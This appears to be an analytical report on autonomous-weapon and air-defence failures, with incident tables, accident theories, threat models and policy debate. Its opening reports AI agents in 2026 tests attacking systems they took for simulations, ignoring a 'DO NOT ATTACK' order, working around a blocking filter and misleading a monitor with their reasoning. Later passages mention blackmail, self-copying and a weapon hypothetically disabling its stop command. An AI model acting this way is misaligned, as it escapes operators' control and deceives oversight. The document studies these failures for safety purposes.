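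Both explanations partly fit Mythos 5. Its judgement about what was real was brittle, but its errors served the task and it acted on them very competently. The original incidents are borderline cases of rogue failure, because the final goal was legitimate and nobody had explicitly forbidden the attacks. The three replays in which the model ignored "DO NOT ATTACK" come closest to the definition, but the ban appeared in a summary that also contained conflicting statements about the target, so it was less clear than a direct order from an operator.

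None of this went as far as Hamilton's drone, which attacked its operator's means of control. AISI says that no agent tried to break out of its test environment or attack the institute's own systems. The closest thing to resistance came when Anthropic replayed the incident with a filter that blocked dangerous actions. Mythos 5 often tried to get round the blocks with simple variations on those actions, but it did not attack the filter itself.

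There is some evidence that badly designed rewards can produce such behaviour. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of an earlier attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encouraged cheating for reward did so in 38% of runs. This shows that reward can cause the problem, but it doesn't show that reward caused the real incidents. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and milder examples of it did not become more common as reward training went on.

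### From computer networks to weapons

There is no public evidence that a model like Mythos 5 controlled any of the weapons in the earlier cases. In 2023 Hamilton was helping to run an Air Force project that was preparing six F-16s to fly and perform other tasks autonomously, but software that flies an aircraft need not be a language model. Laboratories have used language models to direct robots since at least 2022. The attacks of 2026, however, all took place over computer networks.

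The results may not transfer to weapons, because a gun that can only fire or hold has far fewer ways to get round its operators than an agent with a computer and an internet connection. Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that their findings come only from cybersecurity exercises. However, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its test environment in about 60% of runs on ordinary programming tasks.

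But one of Anthropic's main reassurances would not apply to a weapon. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything, and says its commercial safeguards would probably have blocked most of it. A weapon is built to attack, so its makers would have to remove any safeguard that stopped it. Armies also train with the equipment they use in war, so a model prone to conclude that its targets are simulated would have plenty of evidence for it.

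A written order may also be a weaker control than a switch. Launchers that a Patriot crew puts on standby stay that way until somebody changes the setting. Mythos 5 usually followed a reminder it had just read, but was less likely to follow it three steps later. Its written reasoning could also mislead monitoring software. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the original incident, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

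## Which failure modes dominate, and how far the record can be trusted

Weapons and targeting systems have usually failed because crew, machine and procedures went wrong together, and brittle software was often part of the problem. No documented failure involved a weapon going rogue, but that is weak evidence about future weapons, because almost none of the machines involved could have formed an aim of its own. The AI agents of 2026, none of which was armed, came closer to rogue behaviour than any known weapon has.

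### Fifteen failures compared

The table covers failures that hurt people, or that hit or endangered something nobody meant to attack. It omits drones that only missed or crashed, Iran's capture of the RQ-170, and the attacks in Libya and near Chasiv Yar, which apparently went as ordered.

The main cause is the error closest to the harm. The contributing causes have five labels:

- *procedures*: training, orders and maintenance
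- *information*: something people needed was missing or came late
- *design*: a display or rule worked as specified but did not suit the job
- *fault*: a hardware or software error
- *conditions*: use in circumstances the system was not set up for

Evidence is strong where a detailed official inquiry is public, fair where officials have released only part of their findings or left important questions open, and weak where the explanation rests mainly on unofficial or anonymous sources.

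| System and year | Harm | Control mode | Main cause | Contributing causes | Diagnostic result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, *Vincennes*, 1988 | 290 deaths | Person authorised | Misidentification | Procedures, information, design, conditions | Integration | Strong |
| Phalanx, *El Paso*, 1989 | 1 death | Probably automatic | Design | Procedures | Brittle, partly integration | Weak |
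| Patriot, Dhahran, 1991 | 28 deaths | Automatic | Fault | Information, conditions | Brittle | Strong |
| Phalanx, *Jarrett*, 1991 | Minor damage | Automatic | Misidentification | Unknown | Unclear | Weak |
| Phalanx, *Yugiri*, 1996 | 1 aircraft | Probably automatic | Misidentification | Procedures, design | Brittle, partly integration | Weak |
| Patriot, Tornado, 2003 | 2 deaths | Person authorised | Misidentification | Procedures, information, design, fault, conditions | Brittle and integration | Strong |
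| Patriot, F/A-18, 2003 | 1 death | Automatic | Misidentification | Procedures, information, fault, conditions | Brittle and integration | Fair |
| Oerlikon gun, Lohatla, 2007 | 9 deaths | Manual | Fault | Procedures, information | Mechanical, probably integration | Fair |
| Maven, Barisha, 2019 | 2 deaths | Person authorised | Misidentification | Information | Integration | Weak |
| Tor-M1, Flight PS752, 2020 | 176 deaths | Person authorised | Misidentification | Procedures, information | Integration | Fair |
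| Aegis, *Gettysburg*, 2024 | 1 aircraft | Person authorised | Misidentification | Procedures, information, fault | Integration and software fault | Strong |
| US Navy drone boats, 2025 | A capsized boat and a collision | Unclear | Fault | Procedures | Probably integration | Weak |
| Stray Ukrainian drones, 2025–26 | Damage to a chimney and an oil depot | Preset route | Jamming or spoofing | Unknown | Brittle | Fair |
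| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | 3 aircraft | Probably a pilot | Misidentification | Unknown | Unknown | Weak |
| Maven Smart System, Minab, 2026 | 157 deaths | Person authorised | Stale data | Procedures, information, design | Integration | Fair |

Some entries are judgement calls. Minab could count as misidentification, since people mistook a school for a military site. *Vincennes* is labelled "conditions" because, as Bode and Watts point out, the ship was fighting close to an airfield and so lost the warning time its long-range radar should have given. The control mode can also be uncertain. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) describes humans as "in the loop" for both Patriot shootdowns of 2003, but by Hawley's account the battery that hit the F/A-18 fired by itself once its launchers were ready.

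The ranking of causes depends heavily on which column one counts.

| Cause | Main cause | Contributing cause | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Fault | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Design | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Jamming or spoofing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stale data | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Procedures | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Missing information | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Changed conditions | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Someone who counted only main causes would conclude that armies need better recognition software, but counting contributing causes would lead them to spend the money on training and data links instead.

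Misidentification is also less of a machine problem than the total of nine cases implies. Machines made the error in four (*Jarrett*, *Yugiri* and the two Patriot shootdowns). People made it on *Vincennes*, at Barisha, in Tehran and probably over Kuwait. In the ninth case, on *Gettysburg*, the equipment failed to identify the jets and people guessed.

Counting deaths gives a different picture, because a person authorised the attack in *Vincennes*, PS752 and Minab, which together account for about 94% of the deaths in the table. This does not show that automatic weapons are safer, because there are no counts of encounters with which to compare death rates.

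### Is "brittle" the right word?

Integration failure is more common than brittle failure. Of the 15 cases, 11 are at least partly integration failures and six are brittle failures, including four that are both. Only Dhahran and the stray drones are brittle failures alone. Two cases are too unclear to classify.

However, this result partly reflects how closely each accident was studied. A close study of any organisation turns up poor training and lost messages, so almost any accident studied that way looks like an integration failure. The cases with strong evidence have 3.5 contributing causes on average, those with fair evidence 2.2, and those with weak evidence 0.8. *El Paso* may have had as complicated a history as the Tornado shootdown, but no detailed inquiry into it is available.

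Even so, brittleness alone does not explain the pattern. The computers on *Vincennes* tracked the airliner's altitude correctly, and Maven's detection of a vehicle at Barisha was apparently correct. More robust recognition software would not have changed either outcome.

### What investigators look for

Investigators tend to find the kind of cause they look for. A congressional subcommittee asked GAO whether software had caused the failure at Dhahran. GAO's auditors checked the battery's programs down to selected machine instructions and confirmed a software fault. The naval officers who investigated *Vincennes* concentrated on the crew. Iran's civil investigators treated military actions as outside their remit.

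Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that this bias is systematic. Military operators usually staff the boards of inquiry and want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials, so they rarely examine how a system came to be designed as it was. The official report on *Vincennes* mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that built Aegis. It did give design some attention, though, since it recommended better displays.

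The narrow definition of software failure, under which Aegis did not fail, also leaves only the crew to blame for a bad requirement. If the main cause were taken to be the earliest known error instead of the last, design would rank first, with about seven of the 15 cases. The design errors include Patriot's clock arithmetic, its broad missile criteria, and the Phalanx rules that don't account for who is in an aircraft.

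### Three theories of accidents

Ding contrasts this argument with the two theories that scholars usually apply to military accidents. According to *normal-accident theory*, accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that steps follow one another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Tight coupling requires central control, but complex problems require decisions by the people on the spot who understand them, and no organisation can fully have both. Supporters of the more hopeful *high-reliability theory* studied organisations with good safety records, such as the crews of American nuclear aircraft carriers. They concluded that experience, deference to expertise and a habit of learning from mistakes can keep dangerous technology safe.

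In Ding's own *software-development theory*, the causes of failure arise years earlier. American military software has typically followed a "waterfall" model, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor builds the system, and soldiers try it only near the end. As a result, confusing controls remain, weaknesses that users would have noticed stay hidden, and known problems become too expensive to fix. Hawley recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

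| Theory | Who matters most | What sets off the accident | Case that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Designers and the organisation using the system | Parts interact in a way nobody expected | Radars that created a false missile before the F/A-18 shootdown |
| High reliability | The organisation using the system | A mistake that an inexperienced crew does not catch | *Gettysburg*, whose group had barely trained together |
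| Software development | Contractors and procurement officials | A predictable problem that nobody fixed | Patriot's known tendency to misclassify aircraft |

Ding accepts that most accidents contain something of each theory. Ding's best evidence for the third concerns Aegis. Three weeks after the *Vincennes* shootdown, Congress's auditors published a report that criticised the system's testing as unrealistic. They had finished their interviews four months before the shootdown, so hindsight can hardly have shaped what people told them.

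A 2017 collision also supports the theory, though no weapon was involved. The destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew had become confused about which station controlled the ship's steering and propellers. The Navy had replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens without consulting its own human-factors experts, and the crews it later asked overwhelmingly preferred the old controls. The captain often ran the system in a backup mode that removed some safeguards. High-reliability theory generally treats experienced people's freedom to depart from procedure as a strength, but here that freedom made things worse.

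For contrast, Ding describes the software used to plan the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. An Air Force team had developed it with constant feedback from users, and when the number of flights overloaded it, the team repaired it within 12 hours. This is only one success, though, and mistakes in that task were less deadly than mistakes with missiles.

The bigger weakness is the lack of a comparison group. If the waterfall model was the normal way to build military software, most accidents will involve waterfall systems whether or not the method causes them. If 90% of systems came from waterfall projects and the method made no difference to safety, three accidents chosen at random would still all involve waterfall systems 73% of the time (0.9³). Ding's tracing of particular flaws to particular decisions is more persuasive than the pattern across cases.

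Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) has since applied the argument to policy. It calls brittleness and opacity "upstream design problems, not operator problems" and urges Congress to require safety standards before the military awards a contract. On Ding's theory, this would help only if soldiers took part in the testing, because engineers certifying a system alone could miss the same flaws.

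### The Army and the Navy

Patriot and Aegis come closer to a controlled comparison. Kahn and colleagues show that the two systems have nearly the same settings, including a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, but the two services used them very differently.

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several sailors help to identify each track, even when the system can do so itself |
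| Training | Rote drills, mainly against ballistic missiles | Manuals that warned of faulty equipment and stressed the sailor's responsibility |
| Typical error | The crew trusted a wrong label | The crew overlooked correct data in 1988 and guessed when data were missing in 2024 |

The Army admitted in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had let officers' skills in following other air traffic "atrophy". But the Navy's distrust of its equipment did not protect it either. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF might be malfunctioning and advised crews to send aircraft to look at a silent contact. If there was no time for that, it said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The crew of *Gettysburg* made much the same assumption in 2024.

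Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach removes the risk. It is harder to say which is safer. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in a month while facing nine enemy missiles. *Gettysburg* shot down one in a campaign in which the Houthis had tried to attack American ships more than 200 times, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Navy's record looks much better, but Patriot crews had 41,000 coalition flights around them, and no comparable count exists for the Red Sea. Ballistic missiles also leave less time for human checks, so the Army had more reason than the Navy to prefer automatic mode.

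### What never reaches the record

Governments keep much of the best evidence secret. The Defense Science Board published a short summary of its Patriot study, but the full report is classified, and the summary itself says there was often too little data to establish exact causes. South Africa's report on Lohatla and the Pentagon's on Minab are also unpublished. While investigating the loss of the jets over Kuwait, Central Command declined to discuss the suspected role of Kuwaiti fighters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. Bode and Watts add that manufacturers and defence ministries are unlikely to publish failed tests, where the first signs of a new kind of failure would probably appear.

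Successes are no easier to count. The Army claimed that Patriot destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia in 1991 and 40% of those fired at Israel. Bode and Watts cite a congressional report that put the share below 9%. Part of the gap came from counting a success whenever a Patriot exploded close enough to a Scud, whether or not it destroyed the warhead. The argument went on for years, and *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews its technical side in 58 pages. Published error rates differ even for the small number of engagements in 2003. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives 18%, for two shootdowns in 11 engagements. Ding also counts the F-16 that fired at a Patriot and gives 25%, for three incidents in 12.

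Databases built from news reports have these problems too, and some of their own. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, has a Patriot record that reproduces a 2004 article from The Register, which quotes GAO's 1992 report. The record adds no new facts, though it may look like a third source. A database's contents also depend on which articles people happen to add. For example, Janes repeated U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary of the *Gettysburg* inquiry. The summary leaves out the equipment faults, so someone working from the Janes article would enter "human error".

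Careful researchers make copying errors too. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the official inquiry found that the system could not do this. In one passage, Bode and Watts write that the system showed the airliner descending, which contradicts their own earlier, correct account.

Fame probably influences which failures get studied more than anything else does. Bode and Watts chose three airliner shootdowns because they were arguably the most prominent. Ding used only American cases because the archives and interviewees were in the United States. The table has the same bias. American forces operated the system in ten of its 15 cases, although at least 89 countries' militaries use automated air defences. The table also omits Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Russian-made Buk missile shot down over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. Some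 experts think the launcher's crew mistook it for a Ukrainian military transport, but nobody has established which mode the launcher was in. Including it would probably make misidentification the main cause in ten of 16 cases.

Almost everyone harmed in these cases was a civilian or on the weapon's own side. If a drone attacks the wrong group of enemy soldiers, its owners may never notice the error, or may count the attack as a success.

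### What zero rogue cases can show

Suppose first that the 13 failures with a clear enough diagnosis were a random sample of all such failures. If a share *q* of all failures were rogue, then

chance of seeing no rogue failure in *n* cases = (1 − *q*)^*n*

Setting this chance at 5% gives the largest share that the record leaves reasonably plausible, *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Failures examined, none rogue | Largest plausible rogue share |
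|---|---|
| 13 | 21% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even a perfect random sample of this size could not rule out that one failure in five is rogue. These figures are shares of failures rather than missions, so they do not give the chance that a weapon goes rogue on any given day.

The sample is not random, and the direction of the bias matters. Suppose that 20% of failures really are rogue, but that each is only a tenth as likely as an ordinary failure to become public, because most happen in secret tests. Rogue cases would then make up

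(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

of the public record, and the chance of finding none in 13 would be 73%. Without the bias it would be 5.5%. The bias could also run the other way, since a weapon that turned on its crew would make headlines everywhere. For deaths in the field, publicity probably wins. For odd behaviour on a test range, secrecy probably does.

The more serious problem is that the machines in the record mostly lacked the abilities that a rogue failure needs, such as a way to find a route from their own actions to a goal nobody intended. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, shows why this matters. Take two theories about machines that do have those abilities. On the high-risk theory, one in ten of their failures is rogue. On the low-risk theory, it is one in a thousand. Then

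new odds of high risk = old odds × (chance of the record if risk is high ÷ chance of the record if risk is low)

A machine that cannot go rogue will produce no rogue failures on either theory. Both chances are therefore 1, and the odds stay where they were, however many such machines the record contains. Only failures by capable machines, *k* in number, change anything, and the fraction becomes (0.9 ÷ 0.999)^*k*. Starting from even odds:

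| Failures by capable machines, none rogue | Probability of the high-risk theory |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 47% |
| 13 | 20% |
| 30 | 4% |

At most one of the 13 diagnosed failures involved a capable machine. In that case, Minab, Claude reportedly sifted information, but nothing suggests that it affected the outcome. The first or second row therefore applies, and someone who gave the high-risk theory a 50% chance before reading about these accidents should still put it at or very near 50%. Similarly, the absence of boiler explosions on sailing ships was no evidence that steamships would be safe.

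*k* would be small even if simpler trained software also counted as capable. Such software might deserve to count, because the CoinRun agents showed that a machine can pursue a wrong goal without a model of its operators. But trained software is known to have played a part in very few of these failures, and most of the weapons followed rules that people had written.

The evidence about capable machines comes from tests. CNAS mentions the Patriot shootdowns alongside tests in which AI systems lied and tried to blackmail users and copy themselves. The shootdowns show how people can lose control of a machine they misunderstand, but only the tests are evidence about machines with aims of their own.

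Even there, rates vary widely. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, while Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006, a rate nearly 4,000 times lower. The two teams tested different models in different conditions and counted different things. Neither rate is a usable estimate for a similar model controlling a weapon.

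## What the record means for modelling the risks of autonomous weapons

People who model the risks of autonomous weapons should plan mainly for brittle and integration failures, which can cause a catastrophe without any machine going rogue. They should give goal subversion less weight for now, and more as the software becomes more capable. They can't determine that weight from past accidents, but they can use those accidents to trace how harm happens and which safeguards would have prevented it.

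### A threat model from past failures

A **threat model** describes what can be harmed, who or what could harm it, how the harm would happen, and what safeguard would prevent it. The term comes from computer security, where the source of harm is usually an attacker, but with weapons the source is often the owner's own equipment.

In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a friendly British Tornado returning from a mission. The aircraft's transponder was silent, the Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles were very broad, and the crew trusted the system when it classified the Tornado as a missile. A data link carrying flight plans might have prevented the shootdown.

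The table applies the same method to the main failure modes. Most entries come from accidents in the record, but the last two are hypothetical.

| Failure mode | Path to harm | Safeguard that helps | Safeguard that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | Software labels a friendly jet a missile | A second source of identity, such as flight plans | A confirm button for a crew that sees only the label |
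| Distribution shift | Snow or camouflage breaks the patterns a classifier learned | Tests in the new conditions | More test pictures from the old conditions |
| Stale data | An old database entry puts a school on a target list | A fresh check of every entry above a certain age | Faster planning software |
| Spoofing | False satellite signals lead a drone astray | A camera that compares the ground with stored images | Encryption of the operator's orders |
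| Mechanical fault | A gun swings towards its own side | End-stops that limit where it can point | A rule that people choose every target |
| Automation bias | An officer approves a wrong recommendation | Training that includes the machine's typical errors | A second officer who reads the same screen |
| Goal subversion from outside | A hijacker gives a drone a new target | Encryption of the operator's orders | Better target recognition |
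| Goal subversion from within | A weapon disables its stop command to score more hits | A disarming switch that the software cannot reach | Better target recognition |

Encryption appears in both safeguard columns, so a weapon's maker cannot sensibly describe the weapon as "secure" without naming the threat.

Modellers also have to avoid counting one safeguard twice. Two officers provide barely more protection than one if both rely on the same false label. Much the same was true of the two Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile.

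### One fault in a thousand drones

Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system can do before a person corrects it. Even without a bad goal, an autonomous weapon could, at worst, keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. If other weapons of the same type had the same flaw, many could attack friendly forces at once, which Scharre calls "mass fratricide".

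Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones. In one case, each drone independently has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong target. In the other, all the drones share a software fault that has a 1% chance of appearing that day, and if it does, every drone attacks the wrong target.

expected errors, independent = 1,000 × 0.01 = 10

expected errors, shared fault = 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10

| | Independent errors | Shared fault |
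|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong attacks | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no wrong attacks | About 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance of more than 30 | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Chance of 1,000 | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 1% |

The first force would make about ten mistakes on almost every mission, and commanders would soon learn to allow for them. The second would appear to work perfectly for a long time and then might destroy a town or a friendly brigade. A report that gave only the average would make the two forces look equally safe.

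Testing more copies of a weapon does little to find a fault they all share. If 1% of conditions trigger it, a test of 100 drones in one set of conditions has a 1% chance of revealing it. Testing one drone in 100 different conditions has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and is probably cheaper.

Another defence is to vary the software. If the army splits the force into five groups of 200 with separately written software, each with its own 1% chance of a fault, the expected number of wrong attacks is still ten. Accidents would be more frequent but much smaller, because the chance that at least one group fails rises to 4.9% while the chance that all five fail falls to one in 10 billion.

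Those figures are based on the optimistic assumption that separately written programs fail independently. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students wrote 27 versions of a program for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. In a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance, because people given the same specification tend to find the same parts hard.

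The delay before a person intervenes can matter more than the fault itself. If the faulty drones attack one at a time, five seconds apart, and an operator stops them after two minutes, about 24 will have hit the wrong targets. If all 1,000 dive within the same ten seconds, they will all have hit the wrong targets before the operator sends the stop command.

### False alarms between automated forces

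If an opponent's weapons react automatically, one side's error could escalate into a battle. No such case is known, but two nuclear false alarms are useful precedents.

On 9 November 1979, a simulation of a massive Soviet missile attack got into the live warning system at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks from the air and space. The computers showed the attack as real, and fighters took off. Officers checked the warning satellites and radars directly, found no launches, and decided within minutes that the alarm was false. The AI agents of 2026 made the opposite mistake when they treated real computer systems as simulated.

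On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system signalled the launch of five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would not begin with so few missiles, and that he did not fully trust the system. In this brittle failure, the satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches.

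In both cases people had a few minutes and some information that did not come from the faulty system. The officers at NORAD had other sensors, and Petrov had an idea of how a nuclear war would start. A computer programmed to wait for confirmation from ground radar would also have held back in 1983, so human judgement is not the only possible safeguard. But somebody would have had to write that rule in advance, while Petrov could work it out on the spot. The two cases are also a biased sample, because few people would survive to study a false alarm that started a nuclear war.

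Scharre worries that accidents between automated forces would unfold at machine speed, leaving no such minutes. He has compared this "flash war" to the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down by about 9% within minutes. A five-second automatic pause in trading one important contract helped end the fall, but two armies have no higher body that could impose a pause on them.

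A simple model separates the effect of speed from the effect of the rules. Suppose a false alarm makes force A fire 10 shots. Force B answers each incoming shot with *b* shots, and A answers each of those with *a* shots. After *n* exchanges,

size of A's next volley = 10 × (*a* × *b*)^*n*

| | Both sides answer with 80% of what they receive | Both sides answer with 120% |
|---|---|---|
| *a* × *b* | 0.64 | 1.44 |
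| A's volley after 5 exchanges | 1 shot | 62 shots |
| Time, if each reply takes 5 seconds | 50 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Time, if each reply takes 30 minutes | 5 hours | 5 hours |

The fighting grows only if *a* × *b* is above 1, however fast the machines are. Their speed determines whether anyone has time to change the rules before the volleys get large. Neither side can calculate the product in advance, because each knows only its own rule.

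Something similar happened on Amazon in 2011. One bookseller's program kept its price for a biology book at 0.9983 times a competitor's, while the competitor's program kept its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each rule made some sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27% a round, until the book cost more than $23 million.

Real forces would run out of ammunition, and commanders would not normally let weapons return fire shot for shot. A gun like Phalanx, which fires only at objects approaching its ship, does not strike back at the launcher, so it adds little to the cycle of retaliation unless it hits an aircraft with people in it. The danger comes mainly from weapons that are allowed to attack an enemy's launchers, ships or command posts without human approval. Requiring a person to approve those attacks would not slow the fast defensive weapons.

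### Whether rogue scenarios belong in the model

Some researchers think talk of rogue AI distracts from harm that is already happening. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued this in a March 2023 statement about AI in general. In 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues applied a milder version of the argument to weapons. They wrote that autonomous weapons had lately received less attention than superintelligent AI, although the danger from them depends on fewer assumptions about future technology. The accidents support this argument, because research on machine goals could not have saved the people who died, but a working transponder or an updated database entry would have.

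Others want the risk model to include goal subversion now. Colijn and Podar list misaligned goals among the technical risks of autonomous weapons, and *AI Weapons and the Danger of Losing Human Control* (Overton, 2026) warns of AI weapons that people may soon be unable to understand or control. Their case depends on general-purpose AI moving into weapons, and some evidence suggests it is getting closer. The Pentagon used Claude for operational planning and cyber work in early 2026, and a presidential memorandum in June called for adapting commercial and open-source AI to military use.

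Scharre's framework makes the choice between a rogue and a brittle machine less stark because it covers failures from any cause. He uses it to assess how likely a system is to depart from its operator's intentions and how much damage it could do before someone corrects it. He noted in 2016 that a more general AI might adapt better to new situations but could bring more serious problems. Stix and colleagues recommend limits on where an AI system works, what it can act on and what permissions it has. These limits likewise do not depend on knowing the system's goals.

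This third position is the most convincing, with one qualification. Shared safeguards protect against goal subversion only if the software cannot override them. Consider a drone that must stop after 30 minutes. If its planning software enforces the limit, the limit will usually contain a drone that is lost, jammed or confused. A separate timer that cuts power to the warhead contains those drones as well as one whose software overrides the limit to pursue its goal.

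The separate timer can be worth buying even if a rogue failure is very unlikely:

break-even probability = extra cost of the safeguard ÷ cost of the harm it prevents

If the timer adds $1,000 to each of 1,000 drones, and a rogue failure would do $1 billion of damage, the timer pays for itself once the chance of that failure over the drones' lifetime exceeds 0.1%. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% and someone who thinks it is 20% should therefore both buy the timer. They would still disagree about expensive measures, such as keeping general-purpose AI out of weapons altogether.

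### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American rule, Directive 3000.09, mostly follows this approach. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. If a weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or request more input from its operator. The Pentagon must also be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, whether the weapon is rogue or brittle.

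Three senior officials have to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. If a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially, it needs approval again. This rule is a sensible defence against distribution shift, but it is hard to apply to software that engineers can retrain overnight, as they did with Maven in 2022.

The directive's exceptions cover much of what has gone wrong. Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks do not need the senior review, an exemption that appears to cover Phalanx and the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, the kind of software that came closest to rogue behaviour in 2026. It also does not apply to systems that are not weapons, which probably include the planning software behind the Minab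 strike. CSIS argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon system.

In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson quoted by Breaking Defense said that no weapon had yet needed the review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of it for urgent military need, although Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 text replaced "shall" with "will", which sounds more like a prediction than a duty. A Pentagon official attributed the change to the department's style guide.

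The June memorandum set a 3 September deadline for updating the directive, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, quotes the memorandum's aim to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and warns against compressing tests or reducing human judgement over the use of force. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. A Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

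Brandi Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command. The Patriot shootdowns show why a revision should not shorten testing and training, even though speed is not dangerous in itself.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The reliability of general-purpose AI became an issue in a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February 2026. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he supported partly autonomous weapons and accepted that fully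 autonomous ones might be critical to national defence. But he wrote that today's frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that proper guardrails did not exist. He also said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research on reliability.

In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred the military and its contractors from using Claude. A federal judge in California called this "unlawful retaliation" in August (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one in a parallel case. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on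 Anthropic*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The request was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*).

Amodei and the Pentagon were worried about different rows of the threat model. Amodei described an unreliable machine, which is closest to a brittle failure. The Pentagon feared that a supplier's restrictions could override a commander during an operation, which from its point of view resembles goal subversion from outside. Both concerns are reasonable, and neither ruling seems to have depended on whether a language model can safely run a weapon.

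Amodei had a commercial interest in how people saw his company, but the cyber tests that July supported his point about reliability. His proposed limit would not have prevented the missile strike on the school at Minab two days after his statement, because people had approved that strike.

### The Geneva conference

International rules will not provide the missing safeguards soon. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, held a review conference in Geneva. The 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban on autonomous weapons, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

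*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status are undecided. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both American and Russian opposition. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called the outcome an "empty agreement".

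That may be too harsh, since even a non-binding text could include something useful, such as a hotline for reporting accidents. But anyone modelling a clash between automated forces should assume for now that neither side knows the other's rules for returning fire.

### Signs that goal subversion deserves more weight

Goal subversion should gain weight when weapons acquire the abilities it needs, without waiting for the first rogue attack. A rough formula is

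rogue share of failures = share of failures that involve capable machines × share of those that are rogue

If one in ten failures of capable machines is rogue, but capable machines account for only 1% of all failures, the rogue share is 0.1%. If they come to account for half, it rises to 5%, although nobody has learned anything new about how such machines behave. Five changes would push the estimate up:

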